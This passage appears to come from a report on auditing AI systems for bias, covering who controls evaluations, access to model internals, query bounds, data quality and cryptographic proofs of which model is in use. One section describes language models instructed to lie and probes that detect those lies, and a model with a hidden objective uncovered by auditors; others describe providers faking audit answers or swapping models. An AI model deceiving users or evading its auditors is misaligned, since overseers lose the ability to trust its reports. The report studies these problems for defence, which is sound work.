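As the hiring example showed, whoever chooses the fairness criterion has great power over the verdict, and no professional exam tests whether someone is entitled to that power. The applicants have a strong claim to it because they have to live with the result. They may also know what to look for. A woman who was rejected after a career break might suggest a test that would not occur to the vendor's statistician.

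Advocates of this view think consultation is too weak, because the people who consult others can ignore what they hear. An internal audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about workshops full of "feel-good moments" and sticky notes. The workshops had led to a couple of product tweaks at most, and never to changes in the model, code or data.

A survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggests that even consultation is uncommon. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI audits, interviewed ten leaders in the field, and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Among the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) called it critical, but only two linked to documents showing that they had done it.

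Some of the others may have involved affected people but been unable to prove it, since many auditors sign confidentiality agreements. Still, other answers also suggest that such involvement was limited. Over three quarters of the auditors assessed a model's accuracy and fairness statistically, while only about half checked whether people had a decent way to report harm. Fifteen of 43 said they needed but could not get access to people who had dealt with the system in the real world.

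The sample is small and made up of volunteers. Even in a random sample of 46, a figure of 41% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Most respondents whose location is known were in the United States, the UK or the EU, and only one each was in Africa, Asia and South America. So the survey provides almost no evidence about places that import most of their AI systems, where evaluators may be most distant from the people affected.

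### Who controls an evaluation

Adan and colleagues studied that distance directly, using a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). They divide power, the central idea, into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the tests depend on.

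The other three parts of the framework concern the consequences of that division. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use the infrastructure, such as how long access lasts and who can end it. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the setting it is supposed to describe. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose a target, publish the findings and repeat the work without anyone's approval.

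The two kinds of authority can come apart, which gives four possible arrangements:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator controls the design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Others control the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

If a women's organisation designs an excellent test of a hiring model but has to run it through an account that the vendor can close, the arrangement is dependent innovation. If the organisation only supplies realistic CVs for a test that the vendor designs, runs and scores, the arrangement is extractive collaboration, even if the report thanks the organisation. Under constrained independence, the organisation controls both the test and the means to run it, and is limited mainly by money or staff time. A group that runs somebody else's test on its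 own equipment has execution without design.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Two of the dependent innovation projects were critiques that did not involve running any models, so their classification is provisional.

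In one of the extractive cases, hospitals in five African countries collected ultrasound scans of 120 pregnant patients for a study led from Barcelona. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. The researchers trained the model on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the cost of hardware does not explain why the African sites were left out of the analysis.

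Masakhane, an African research community, had much more say over its Uhura project, which translated two English-language tests into six African languages. Masakhane then ran the tests on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using free credits that OpenAI provided and could withdraw. Adan and colleagues classify the project as dependent innovation with partial independence.

Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. No project that controlled only its design got beyond partial independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on high-end processors for a speech recognition study. A group of South African universities used its own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer annotators to study the sentiment of tweets in five languages.

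This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Adan and colleagues define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, which, as they acknowledge, partly builds in a link with infrastructure authority. They also count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. Sunbird might have scored lower under a stricter rule.

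A more important limitation for bias audits is that the projects classed as constrained independence tested models their own teams had trained or adapted. They show that African groups can evaluate models without a technology company's continuing goodwill, but they are closer to first-party evaluation than to an outsider's check.

### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues also asked whether the pattern came from a shortage of resources in Africa or from how organisations share out the work. They examined three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. The exercises tested for safety rather than bias, but they show how evaluators from different countries divide authority. The study covers ten member institutes and has 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it could have joined.

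In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, had no documented role in the November 2024 pilot. In the February 2025 multilingual exercise, its staff marked the models' Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore ran all the main tests on its own platform and wrote the marking guide.

Kenya's role grew in the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Its staff built ten new tasks and tools about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, and the lead institutes' framework determined the scoring. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya is not recorded as having run a model.

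Who controls the scoring can affect the results. The exercise used AI models as markers, and their scores differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. In most risk categories, these differences were most frequent for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could spot mistakes in Kiswahili more easily than almost anyone else in the network, but they had no control over the AI markers. The records do not show that giving Kenya control would have fixed the problem.

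Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in any of the exercises, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. Kenya and Canada may have preferred their roles. Adan and colleagues relied entirely on public documents, which cannot show whether a country chose its role or was constrained to it, and which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The judgements are qualitative. Three researchers coded every project separately and resolved disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they disagreed. The twelve projects are not a representative sample, and they include two of the joint exercises, so the two halves of the study overlap.

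Adan and colleagues propose that in future exercises each participant lead the work on at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also propose that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build.

### The case against giving affected people control

People affected by a system may have reasons to prefer one conclusion. A rejected applicant who is suing the employer has a conflict of interest, as the vendor does. Affected people also disagree with one another. Women and men who applied for the same job might choose different fairness criteria, and somebody would have to decide who speaks for each group.

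Giving authority to a local institution does not solve this. Kenya's AI Safety Institute is part of the government, and Kenyans who have lost money to fraud might not see it as representing them. Skills are also a difficulty. Birhane and colleagues find that civil society organisations are often good at communicating results and campaigning on them, but sometimes lack the technical capacity for complex statistics.

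These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of authority than to others. A stake in the outcome is a good reason to have a say in which harms an evaluation covers and which disparities are tolerable, but it is a bad qualification for calculating the result. Affected people could therefore set the criterion in advance and have the right to publish the report, while someone with no stake calculates the result and shows each step. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call for directly involving the people most likely to suffer harm, though they admit that this is difficult and expensive to do well.

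### When an audit is the wrong response

A hiring model that screens out likely trade union members could still pass an audit for sex bias, and the employer could then advertise the system as "independently audited" even though nobody should use it. Critics call this practice audit-washing, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes as powerful interests using audits to create an impression of accountability without the substance.

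The worry applies even to honest auditors. Auditors usually assume that a system will be used, and they test how well it works. If police want to scan the faces of everyone at a demonstration, an auditor can check whether the error rate is the same for each ethnic group. Improving the system until it passes would make it fairer in one respect, but also a better tool for surveillance. Birhane and colleagues cite the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power as examples of harms that audits cannot properly address. They think opponents of such systems will need arguments from morality or rights.

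The public may also read more into an audit than the auditor intended. Groves and colleagues cite a UK poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market. Someone who believes this could mistake a narrow report on selection rates for official approval.

A related objection is that private auditors lack public authority. When a law forbids discrimination and leaves private firms to check for it, those firms decide much of what the law means in practice, although no voter or court chose them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes how organisations turn legal duties into projects of their own. Private auditors also usually cannot enforce their recommendations. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. By contrast,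 the UK's data protection regulator, which has legal powers, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

Birhane and colleagues provide some evidence that audits often have no effect. They compared 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and government agencies, and found that only some of the audits led to consequences for anyone. Academic authors rarely demanded concrete change when they presented their findings. Birhane and colleagues generally could not establish the direct effects of audits by the three consultancies they examined, partly because clients' interests shape such work and much of it stays private.

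### Why refusing to evaluate has a cost

If evaluators stay away from a harmful system, the deployer may keep using it, and the people it harms will have less evidence. Some companies would welcome this. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies avoid audits because they do not want to know what the audits would find. One said that lawyers block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability".

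Investigations have also helped to end the use of some systems. Birhane and colleagues credit reporters with ending the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a court order against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped to stop a Home Office visa algorithm and to reverse the grades that an algorithm had given to school leavers. In these cases outsiders supplied evidence or legal pressure, and a court or public body could still make the decision. At a workshop in October 2024, Deborah Raji, one of the researchers behind the second audit of face classifiers, called for both better audits and a ban on some uses of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*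 (2024).

The successes show that evaluation does not always legitimise a system, but they do not show how often it helps. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent news outlets and campaigning organisations, whose successes are easier to find than their failures. Most of these investigators also worked without the developer's permission and were free to conclude that nobody should use the system. A consultant hired to calculate one impact ratio does not have that freedom, and the warning about audit-washing applies mainly to that kind of work.

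It is harder to find out how often an audit has kept a harmful system in use. Birhane and colleagues looked for changes that followed an audit, such as a new policy, a fine or a withdrawn product. If a company was about to abandon a system but kept it because of a favourable report, they would probably have recorded the audit as having no documented impact.

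## Whether a verdict on bias needs access to the model's internals

People have mostly argued from principle about whether auditors need access to a model's internals. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published measurements of how much this access adds to an audit, compared with more queries or more computing capacity. Access to internals added little when the auditor wanted to know how differently a model treats two groups, but it mattered a great deal when the auditor could not be sure that the model's answers were genuine.

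### How the experiment works

Goyal and colleagues simulate an audit with a second neural network, which they call a probe. The probe receives whatever an auditor could obtain from the target model and learns to produce the verdict. The method has five steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out and how to score the result. For a demographic parity gap, the score is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one.
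2. Collect target models, or responses from them, for which the researchers already know the right answer.
3. Train the probe on some of these and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this for every combination of access, queries and capacity on a grid. Access runs from the bare prediction through the logit to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the computation). Capacity is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.
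5. Draw curves through the combinations that give equally good audits, like contour lines on a map.

The curves show how many extra queries an auditor would need to make up for seeing fewer of the model's hidden layers. Suppose that 20 queries with every hidden layer visible gave the same error as 60 queries with predictions alone. A developer who refused to open the model could then allow the auditor 40 more queries instead. If the error stayed the same however many layers the auditor saw, access to them would not help with that task.

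Researchers can only do this in a laboratory, because they need every level of access and the true answers. They aim to find patterns that can inform rules on what access real auditors should get.

### Estimating the gap between two groups

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with four numerical features and a yes-or-no protected attribute. During training they rewarded the parity gap in some models and penalised it in others, so that the gaps varied widely. The probe's input was between 4 and 100 queries per model, half from each group, along with the model's responses. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the models and ran the final test on 253 others.

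More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Even with only 4 or 10 queries, access to internals improved the estimate by just 1 to 2 points, although a hidden layer contains much more information than a yes or no.

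A parity gap is a property of a model's outputs, so two models that make the same decision about each applicant have the same gap, even if they work differently inside. Access to internals can only help the auditor guess how the model would answer queries that haven't been sent, and sending them is usually easier.

The same reasoning applies to other criteria that compare outcomes. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on auditing language models with a limited number of queries, measures how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones in each group. The auditor needs the scores, the correct labels and each person's group, but not the model's internals.

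The finding about computing capacity matters less in practice. The probe had to learn from examples how to calculate a gap from a set of responses, but a human auditor already knows the formula and can apply it with almost no computing.

### Checking whether an answer is genuine

All of this assumes that the reported answers came from the model. Goyal and colleagues dropped this assumption in another task, with 1,500 small classifiers. Half of the reported responses were genuine, and the other half were the model's responses to a different input, which the researchers chose so that the decision flipped but still looked plausible. The probe had to tell the two apart.

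The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 is perfect. When the probe had only the model's predictions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. This makes sense because a "reject" looks the same whether the model computed it for this applicant or for someone else.

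Averaged over the different amounts of data and capacity, the logit added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. The resulting average was roughly 0.69, so an auditor with access to every layer would still make many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. When Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute inputs more crudely, the logit alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

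The simulated developer misreported the answers but handed over real activations for the substituted input. A real developer might falsify the activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue that it is harder to fake activations consistently across many layers than to change a yes to a no. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Detecting lies by language models

An auditor may also want to know whether a language model's statements are true, such as its explanation for rejecting someone. Goyal and colleagues studied this with four open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

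The biggest gain came from the hidden layer nearest the output. These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe:

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply and a summary of its word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not make up for the missing layer. Deeper layers each added 0.01 or less to the probe's score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access based on tests of Gemma could be too lax for Mistral.

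The probes were then tested on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In these, a model denied knowing something or gave a wrong multiple-choice answer when the user stated a harmful purpose, or it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. When probes used hidden layers, extra training transcripts made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse on average.

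Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe partly learned to recognise the effects of the instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor therefore could not rely on such a probe to catch a hiring chatbot that gives false reasons, unless someone had tested the probe on similar false reasons.

Deeper access has helped in other investigations. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

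### How far these results reach

The classifiers in the fairness task had only five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, and the synthetic data had no missing or incorrect group labels. The measured trade-offs may not hold for a model that reads CVs, but the argument that a parity gap depends only on outputs holds for a model of any size.

The results are also lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, because a better probe might extract more information from the same layers. But the contour plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

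In these experiments, Goyal and colleagues tested the value of access to activations, but not to weights, training data or documents, which Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see. The fairness task also did not cover why a gap exists or whether it would persist with different applicants, and access to internals may be more useful for those questions.

### How many queries a black-box audit needs

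Statistical theory gives a figure that does not depend on a trained probe. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use a bound for an auditor who samples at random from a large pool of cases. If the smaller group contributes *n* queries, the chance that the measured gap differs from the gap in the pool by γ or more is at most

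4 × exp(−γ²*n* / 2)

To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs *n* = 2 ln(4/δ) / γ² queries per group. Limiting the error to five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 2 × 4.38 ÷ 0.0025, or about 3,500 queries per group. Limiting it to one point takes about 88,000. The bound is conservative because it covers every possible pair of selection rates. The usual normal approximation gives about 770 per group for the five-point target, even in the worst case, when both rates are 50%.

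Neither calculation involves the size of the model, so an auditor needs no more queries for a language model with 70 billion parameters than for a classifier with 900, as long as the answers are genuine and the sample is random.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for a method that needs fewer queries and reveals less about the model. Their auditor submits one person from each group, say a man and a woman. The developer returns only a comparison: +1 if only the man passes, −1 if only the woman passes, and 0 if they get the same decision.

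The average of these comparisons is the parity gap. If the auditor pairs the men and women in the hiring example at random, only the man passes in 0.30 × 0.79 = 23.7% of pairs, and only the woman passes in 0.70 × 0.21 = 14.7%. The difference is 0.09, as before. Pairing them differently would change both percentages but not the difference between them.

The auditor needs fewer queries because it learns a rule that predicts the comparison for any pair. Ajarra and Basu call this rule a bias probe, but Goyal and colleagues use "probe" in a different sense. The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules, draws pairs at random, and queries a pair only if the remaining candidates disagree about it. After each query, the auditor discards every candidate that the answer contradicts. If the final rule is wrong on at most a share ε of pairs, the gap it gives is within 2ε of the true one, since each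 wrong comparison is off by at most 2.

Two properties of the candidate set determine how many pairs the auditor must check. One is its dimension *d*, which measures how many different patterns of answers the candidates can produce. The other is its star number *s*, the largest number of candidates that each differ from a single reference candidate on exactly one pair, with a different pair for each. If *s* is 20, the auditor may have to check all 20 pairs to be sure that the reference is right.

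Ajarra and Basu prove that drawing *N* = (*d* + ln(4/δ)) / ε pairs is enough. When *s* is smaller than *N*, the number that the auditor has to query is at most a constant multiple of

(*e* − 1) × *s* × ln(*eN*/*s*) + ln(2/δ) + 1

Suppose *d* is 10, *s* is 20, and the auditor again wants an error of at most five points with 95% confidence, so that ε is 0.025. Then *N* is 576 and the formula gives about 155 queries, each covering two people. The cautious bound for direct sampling gave about 7,000 queries for the two groups together. This comparison is rough, because the constant in the formula could be large. A matching lower bound shows that any method would need at least roughly 20 queries to learn the rule in this example, again up to a constant.

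The method may be hard to apply, because the candidate set must include the correct rule and the auditor must know enough about the model to write the set down. For a large language model, nobody knows what *s* would be. If it is infinite, choosing queries cleverly doesn't help in the worst case, and the number needed goes back to roughly *d*/ε. The auditor also needs many applicant records to average the learned rule over, even though the developer answers queries about only a few of them.

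Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models they had trained on three public datasets. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a much smaller error than direct sampling. It also did better than trying to rebuild the whole model, except where the rebuilt model was an exact copy. In the COMPAS data on defendants, it found larger disparities among non-white people with several previous arrests. So an auditor can sometimes measure a bias and find which part of the population it affects without seeing the model's internals.

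### Whether the audited model is the one in use

A system may respond differently to an auditor than to its users, either by design or because the developer has changed it since the audit. Auditors cannot detect this by sending more queries of the same kind. The AI Assurance Levels require auditors to check for it at AAL-2 and above.

The simplest is to include check cases, for which the auditor already knows how the system answers ordinary users. Godinot and colleagues calculate how likely these are to expose altered answers. If the developer alters a share *a* of the answers, each check case has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, and there are *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

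1 − (1 − *qa*)^*k*

With *q* at 0.8 and 10% of answers altered, 20 check cases give an 81% chance of detection. If only 1% are altered, the chance is 15%.

Godinot and colleagues improve these odds by hiding from the developer which cases the auditor uses. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of cases, and the developer records the model's answer to every one. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a secret random sample, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to keep the developer from learning which entries were taken. A digital fingerprint of the records prevents later changes. To disguise a disparity, the developer would have to alter answers across the whole set, which makes a check case more likely to reveal the changes.

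In simulations on three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the probability of detection. Retrieving an answer from a one-gibibyte database took only 0.12 seconds. Detection remained very unlikely on a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, even with 50 check cases. The auditor also still needs check cases from the deployed system, because hiding the sample does not show which model produced the answers.

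Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a company is running the language model it claims to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an auditor who has a copy of the advertised model, sends prompts to the company, and calculates how probable the returned texts would be if the claim were true. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, so the test must allow for a range of legitimate behaviour. A company that uses a cheaper model for only a few requests is also hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies a test of this type to a Gemma model and a compressed version of it.

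These tests use only the model's outputs, but the auditor needs its weights to know what outputs to expect. The auditor can get the weights of an open-weight model, but someone would have to supply a copy of a vendor's private hiring model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that related models can behave so similarly that checks on outputs alone are often unreliable, while many stronger methods require access to internals or an honest provider. An auditor may therefore be able to measure a gap without access to internals but still need it to show that the measurement applies to the system in use.

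### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

Cryptography can establish this link without revealing the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a private model.

The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which keeps the model hidden but prevents the company from later claiming that it committed to a different one. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model meets the standard on the audit data and reveals nothing else. After the audit, the company attaches a proof to each decision, showing that the same model produced it from that customer's information. The audit proof covers only the audit data, so Luck and colleagues stress that these data must be fresh and unknown to the company beforehand.

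Proving a decision takes far more computation than making it, though the amount needed has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter language model, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Proving is slower still on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens (words or parts of words).

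*Sable* (November 2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. This is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM's, although some of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor. At that rate, proving the decision on a 1,000-token application would take roughly 15 to 24 seconds. An employer with 10,000 such applications would need about two or three days on one processor, or less if an auditor picked a random sample of decisions to prove.

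*Sable* does not yet hide the weights, so it would not suit a vendor that wants to keep them secret. It cites another recent system, FlashProve, that hides them with similar computational overhead per active parameter, in tests with texts of about 1,000 tokens.

The developer also has to make the commitment. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about how a model was trained, this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or around half an hour for a model with 13 billion. The developer would have to repeat it for every new version.

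Other schemes need less computation but give weaker guarantees. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proves only selected paths through the network, and the auditor can check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. But the developer must disclose the weights and activations on those paths. Secure hardware is another option, though Godinot and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust its manufacturer.

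Systems that prove fairness itself differ in how large a model they can handle and how much they prove. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), the running time of one early system, FairProof, grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so it cannot handle large models. Others, such as FairZK and OATH, prove fairness across a population from aggregate statistics, which is closer to what a bias audit measures. A classifier for job applications is usually much smaller than a language model, so proofs about it should take less computation, but none of the timings above are for such a classifier.

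A commitment also fixes the exact weights, so even a harmless update breaks the link to the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies parity audits of models that their owners may later change. Ajarra and Basu note that an auditor should require the parity gap to stay the same, which is much weaker than requiring the new model to agree with the old one on every case. The developer could then correct errors without failing the audit, but someone would have to measure the gap again.

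### The same test on deployed systems

We still lack an experiment like that of Goyal and colleagues on systems that already make decisions about people. The next steps they name are more audit tasks for large language models and access to weights and training data. For bias, a good start would be to test a hiring or lending model whose developer agreed, or was required, to give the researchers full access.

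The researchers would calculate the disparities from complete decision records, then compare the verdicts of teams with different levels of access. In some trials they would replace part of the evidence without telling the teams, or supply a different version of the model from the one in use. They would follow the system for another year to see whether the teams with more access were better at predicting how it treated new applicants.

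If the teams that saw only outputs reached the same verdicts as the teams with deeper access whenever the evidence was genuine, regulators could require developers to allow enough queries and prove which model is in use, without making them hand over the weights. Otherwise, regulators would have evidence for requiring deeper access.

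## What data an evaluator can use, and what missing data does to the result

Goyal and colleagues found that having more data improves an estimate of a parity gap more than looking deeper inside the model does. But they generated their own data and knew which group every case belonged to. An evaluator of a real hiring model has to get the records from someone else. Those records may be too few or leave out some applicants, and they often don't show anyone's sex or ethnicity.

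### Where the data come from

A comprehensive evaluation may need at least documentation, data, code and models, according to NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), and the people who sent NTIA comments named the lack of access to these as one of the chief barriers to accountability. For a question about bias, the data can come from four places:

| Source | What it can show | What it usually cannot show |
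|---|---|---|
| The developer's records, such as training data and test results | Whose data shaped the model, and which groups the developer tested | How the model treats one employer's applicants |
| The deployer's logs | Who applied, what the model decided and what recruiters did next | People who never reached the log, and often everyone's ethnicity |
| Public benchmarks | How several models compare on the same cases | How a model treats people unlike those in the benchmark |
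| Data gathered from outside, such as test applications or donated records | Treatment that the company did not select for display | Results for the whole pool of applicants |

The deployer's logs are the best source for selection rates if they are complete. In the hiring example, 210 of 1,000 women passed. If the supermarket's software could not read the CVs of 300 of the rejected women and left them out of the log, the log would show 210 passes among 700 women, or 30%, the same as the men's rate. An evaluator could catch this by comparing the log with a separate count of applications, such as the number of confirmation emails.

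Audits have managed with very different amounts of data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021. The institute had only tables of past decisions broken down by gender and could not query the model, but its figures still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. ProPublica got individual records on COMPAS through a public records request, and researchers who studied a US immigration algorithm relied on court orders. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net had neither decisions nor records when it examined a fraud detection model for family allowances in 2023, so it built a replica of the model and tested it on invented cases.

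Companies can also cut off data that outsiders rely on. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, recounts that X ended free access to its research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024. Scraping can replace some of this data, and *Outsider Oversight* notes that several investigators joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a campaign against using anti-hacking laws to block audits that rely on scraping.

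### How many applicants are enough

An evaluator who has only a sample of applicants needs to know how much of the gap could be luck. For two groups with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of the gap is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With 200 men and 200 women, and the same rates of 30% and 21%, this is

√( 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 200 ) = 0.043

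A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated gap, so it runs from about 0.005 to 0.175. The evaluator can barely rule out a gap of zero and cannot tell whether the gap is trivial or large. With 50 people in each group, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one that favours women.

The width of the interval depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 1,000 men and 50 women, the interval still runs from about −0.03 to 0.21. This makes it hard to study combinations of characteristics, such as older women from an ethnic minority, because even a large employer may have few such applicants. If the true gap is 0.09, an evaluator needs about 365 people in each group for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero.

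An evaluator needs more data to show that the impact ratio is below four-fifths than to show that there is a gap. With 200 people per group, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.70 runs from 0.50 to 0.99, using the usual approximation based on the logarithm of the ratio. With 1,000 per group, it runs from 0.60 to 0.82. So even in the full hiring example, where chance was a poor explanation for the gap, the data do not quite establish that the underlying ratio is below 0.80.

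If the evaluator has complete records and only wants to know what share of last year's female applicants passed, the answer is 21%, with no sampling error. The interval matters when the evaluator uses last year's applicants to estimate how the model treats such people in general.

### Small, incomplete and synthetic datasets

Zaccour and colleagues tested how poor data affect an audit. Acting as the company, they trained a model on 70% of a dataset, then audited it with the other 30%, first intact and then damaged in various ways. They repeated this on 100 random splits. One dataset covered 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and the model predicted who would reoffend. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance.

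Small samples sometimes showed bias in the wrong direction. In one case, the model labelled Black people as future reoffenders seven percentage points more often than white people, but over 10% of the samples of 1,000 people and 25% of the samples of 500 suggested a bias against white people. These shares are higher than the standard error formula would predict, probably because they also include the variation from training a new model on each split.

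Zaccour and colleagues found that missing inputs made the measured gap unreliable when auditors had to run the data through the model themselves. In the parole data, this happened after the researchers had removed five to seven of the less important inputs, and in the insurance data after only two or three. When the true disparity was large, the measured gap shrank towards zero. An auditor who does not know the model's full list of inputs cannot tell that any are missing. The problem disappears when the company supplies the model's actual decisions with the data, because the auditor no longer has to query the model.

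Zaccour and colleagues also deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, since such records often have more gaps. With 1% of values missing from the five most important inputs, 28% of the estimates fell outside the range that the intact data gave. Most of these errors would not have changed the verdict, but the deletions made fair models look somewhat biased and very biased models look slightly less biased.

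Companies often want to protect people's privacy before they share data, and their choice of method matters a great deal. One method is to release only counts, such as how many women passed, after adding random noise to each. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single person. A setting called ε controls the noise, and the typical error in a count is √2/ε. At ε = 0.5, that is about three people, which would shift the women's selection rate in the hiring example by only 0.3 percentage points. Zaccour and colleagues found that this setting was good enough for a sample of 1,000, and that larger samples could tolerate more noise.

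The other method is synthetic data, meaning invented records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and all of them understated the disparity every time there was one to find. In data from one of them, PrivBayes, the groups always appeared to fare equally, however biased the model was. Two datasets cannot establish how large a sample every auditor needs, and the researchers created their most biased cases artificially, by reassigning people's race. But the consistent direction of the error is a good reason not to accept a finding of no bias that rests on synthetic data.

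### Guessing who belongs to which group

Many employers do not know their applicants' ethnicity, and some do not record sex. An evaluator may then guess the missing data, and wrong guesses usually make a disparity look smaller.

Suppose that the evaluator in the hiring example guesses sex from first names and gets it wrong for 20% of men and 20% of women, and that the errors have nothing to do with who passed. The 1,000 people labelled as men are really 800 men and 200 women, and the reverse holds for those labelled as women:

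- Labelled as men: 800 × 0.30 + 200 × 0.21 = 282 passes, a rate of 0.282
- Labelled as women: 800 × 0.21 + 200 × 0.30 = 228 passes, a rate of 0.228

The impact ratio is 0.228 ÷ 0.282 = 0.81. It was 0.70 with the correct labels, so the label errors alone raised it above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

For two groups of equal size, an error rate of *e* multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*e*. Here *e* is 0.20, so the gap falls from 0.09 to 0.054. An evaluator who knows the error rate can correct for this by dividing 0.054 by 0.60. But the division increases the standard error, so the corrected estimate is as uncertain as one from a much smaller sample.

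The distortion is worse when one group is a minority. With 9,000 people in the majority and 1,000 in the minority, the same 20% error rate labels 1,800 majority applicants as minority, more than the 800 minority applicants labelled correctly. The measured impact ratio is then 0.92.

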